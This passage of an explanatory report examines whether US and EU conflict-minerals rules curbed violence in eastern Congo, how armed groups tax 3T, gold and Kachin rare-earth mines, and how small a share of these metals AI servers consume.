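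Rockmore and colleagues found no clear effect on violence near 3T mines through 2022. The chance of a violent event in a given month was 69 percent higher in exposed territories with an average number of gold mines. Their study and GAO's share much of their data, design and wording, so the two should count as one piece of evidence.

None of the comparisons within Congo can remove the effect of the M23 rebellion. M23 fought in North Kivu, all of which is in the policy area, in 2012 and again from 2021, for reasons that had little to do with the American reporting law. This is less of a concern for the gold result, which also appears in data ending in 2016, before M23 resumed fighting, and depends on how many gold mines each territory has. The studies also can't fully separate the effect of the American law from that of Congo's own mining ban.

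There is therefore fairly strong evidence that the law failed to bring peace, but weaker evidence that it caused the later violence. The SEC disagreed with some of GAO's findings and criticized its methods, but the adjustments GAO made did not materially change its results.

### What companies can trace

The law has been more successful at making companies look at their suppliers. Companies identified more than 1,000 smelters and refiners worldwide in their reports, compared with about 180 before, according to the EU Tax Observatory's *Supply Chain Due Diligence Impacts and Avoidance through Legal Havens* (2025). But companies can avoid the law by operating through countries that don't have one.

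In 2023, 1,017 companies filed reports. GAO estimates that 62 percent of those that investigated their supply chains could not determine where their minerals came from. Only 15 percent could say whether the minerals had financed armed groups, and all of those said the minerals had not. After a court struck down part of the rule, SEC staff said in 2017 that they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that omitted the investigation from their reports.

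In most tracing programs for tin, tantalum and tungsten (the 3Ts), inspectors approve a mine, agents seal its ore in tagged, numbered bags, and exporters pass the records to the smelter. A tag proves where a bag was sealed, which may not be where the ore was mined. Global Witness reported in 2022 that the most widely used program had let ore from unapproved mines, including some occupied by armed groups, enter the supply chain in bags from approved mines. By December 2023, UN experts judged that checks on the 3Ts had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu.

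Gold is even harder to trace because refiners can melt it together with gold from anywhere. A 2023 survey found armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfering at 55 percent of small gold mines and 35 percent of tin, tantalum and tungsten (3T) mines. Tracing may partly explain the difference, but armed groups also prefer gold because it is easier to smuggle.

The European Union's conflict minerals regulation has applied since January 2021. It obliges larger importers of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, as ore or metal, to check their suppliers when the material comes from conflict areas anywhere in the world. It does not cover finished goods, so a company that imports servers does not have to investigate the origin of the tantalum in their capacitors. The EU also sanctioned a Rwandan gold refinery in March 2025.

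Neither the American nor the European law can do much about Rubaya while its ore can cross the border and leave Rwanda as a Rwandan product. Checking smelters is more promising than checking thousands of pits, because there are far fewer smelters and nearly all the ore has to pass through one. But smelters that sell mainly to buyers these laws don't cover have little reason to accept audits.

### Who controls Kachin's rare earths

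The Kachin Independence Army (KIA) has fought Myanmar's government since 1961. Companies began mining rare earths on a large scale in Kachin State in the 2010s, as China closed many polluting clay mines in its own south. A militia allied with Myanmar's army controlled the main mining area, around the border town of Pang Wa. The KIA captured the town in October 2024 and soon held most of the surrounding mines.

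To extract the metals, workers pump a solution of ammonium sulfate into holes in the hillside. The ammonium displaces the rare earths bound to the clay, and the liquid carries the metals down to collecting ponds. Workers then add another chemical to turn the dissolved metals into a solid, which they bake into a powder of mixed oxides. Trucks take the powder across the border to Yunnan, and refineries in southern China separate the dysprosium and terbium.

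Rare earth mining in Myanmar leaves polluted water and unstable slopes. *How war in Myanmar is driving a deadly rare earth mining boom* (Fishbein and Naw, 2026) argues that decades of conflict have left the country vulnerable to a secretive industry that endangers workers and pollutes communities.

The KIA's political wing, the Kachin Independence Organization (KIO), now behaves much like the stationary bandits in Congo. It taxes the mines and has issued 14 rules for Chinese operators on labor and environmental restoration, according to Burma News International's *KIO Imposes 14-Point Environmental and Labor Rules on Chinese Rare-Earth Miners*. Local people also treat it as the authority. When Chinese businesses tried to open a mine near the town of Chipwi, villagers asked the KIO to intervene (Burma News International's *Residents oppose push to expand rare-earth mining near Chipwi Town*).

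The KIA's tax could be worth ten times what UN experts estimate M23 earns from Rubaya. The KIA reportedly asked for 35,000 yuan, or about $4,800, per ton. On an assumed 20,000 tons a year, that would bring in $96 million. Outsiders don't know how much the KIA really collects.

### The KIA's leverage over China

Kachin's mines supplied close to half of the world's heavy rare earths before the takeover, so China had few ways to replace that supply quickly. Shipments stopped for a time, and China's imports of rare-earth compounds from Myanmar fell by about half in the first five months of 2025, to roughly 13,000 tons. Ali (2026), in *How Myanmar's rare earth elements reshape China’s supply chain*, argues that the minerals give armed groups leverage over China.

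China has leverage over the KIA too. It is practically the only buyer, its companies run the mines, and it supplies the chemicals. Kachin territory also depends on the Chinese border for fuel, food and medicine. In 2025, Chinese officials reportedly threatened to stop buying the minerals unless the KIA gave up its attack on Bhamo, a town the army needed to keep. The KIA continued the attack for months, and the trade did not stop completely.

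Neither China nor the KIA could force the other to give way, because both would have lost from a long closure. The KIA needed the revenue every month to pay for a war. China could have held out longer, since it has its own mines and stocks, and Chinese companies were opening mines in Shan State under another armed group's protection.

A second buyer would strengthen the KIA's position. *India Seeks Rare Earth Minerals in Myanmar's Rebel-Held Regions* (Tomas, 2025) reports that India began exploratory talks with the group in 2025. But Indian buyers would have to transport the material over poor mountain roads and build plants to separate it. For now, a company that buys dysprosium from a Chinese refinery may be paying indirectly for Kachin ore, and it is no more able to identify the mine than a buyer of tantalum powder is.

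Myanmar's army is trying to take the mines back. A KIO spokesman said the army had launched heavy offensives in at least five Kachin townships as part of a 100-day campaign, according to Burma News International's *Intensified attacks on Kachin State rare-earth sites amid junta’s 100-day military initiative*. This is one side's account. The army also has other reasons to recover land on the Chinese border, but the mines give both sides more reason to fight.

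### How much of these materials goes to AI hardware

AI companies don't publish how much tantalum or dysprosium their servers contain, so any estimate of their use is rough. If the industry builds 3 million AI servers a year, each with no more tantalum than a standard server, those servers would use about 0.04 percent of the tantalum mined worldwide each year.

That estimate is probably too low. Capacitor makers raised the prices of some tantalum parts in 2025 and cited demand from AI servers. If an AI server held 30 grams of tantalum, a hundred times as much, 3 million servers would contain 90 tons, or about 4 percent of world output. Chipmaking would use some more.

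If the ore M23 taxes is spread evenly among the world's tantalum users, AI servers would account for the same share of its Rubaya revenue as of world tantalum use, or between $4,000 and $400,000 a year. The higher figure could pay for many rifles, but M23 could replace that money with revenue from other buyers or other taxes.

Tin is easier to estimate. Eight A100 cards and a standard server contain about 220 grams, so 3 million such servers would need 660 tons, or 0.2 percent of the tin mined each year, only part of which comes from eastern Congo.

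AI's direct use of Kachin's metals is probably smaller still. At the top of the published range, 3 million standard servers would contain 15 tons of rare earths, mostly neodymium in disk drives, which need little or no dysprosium. The 20 million electric cars sold in 2025 would contain about 10,000 tons of rare earths if each had 500 grams in its motor, and car motors run hot enough to need dysprosium. Cooling fans, pumps and the motors in chipmaking machines add to AI's share, but carmakers are much more important customers for Kachin's mines.
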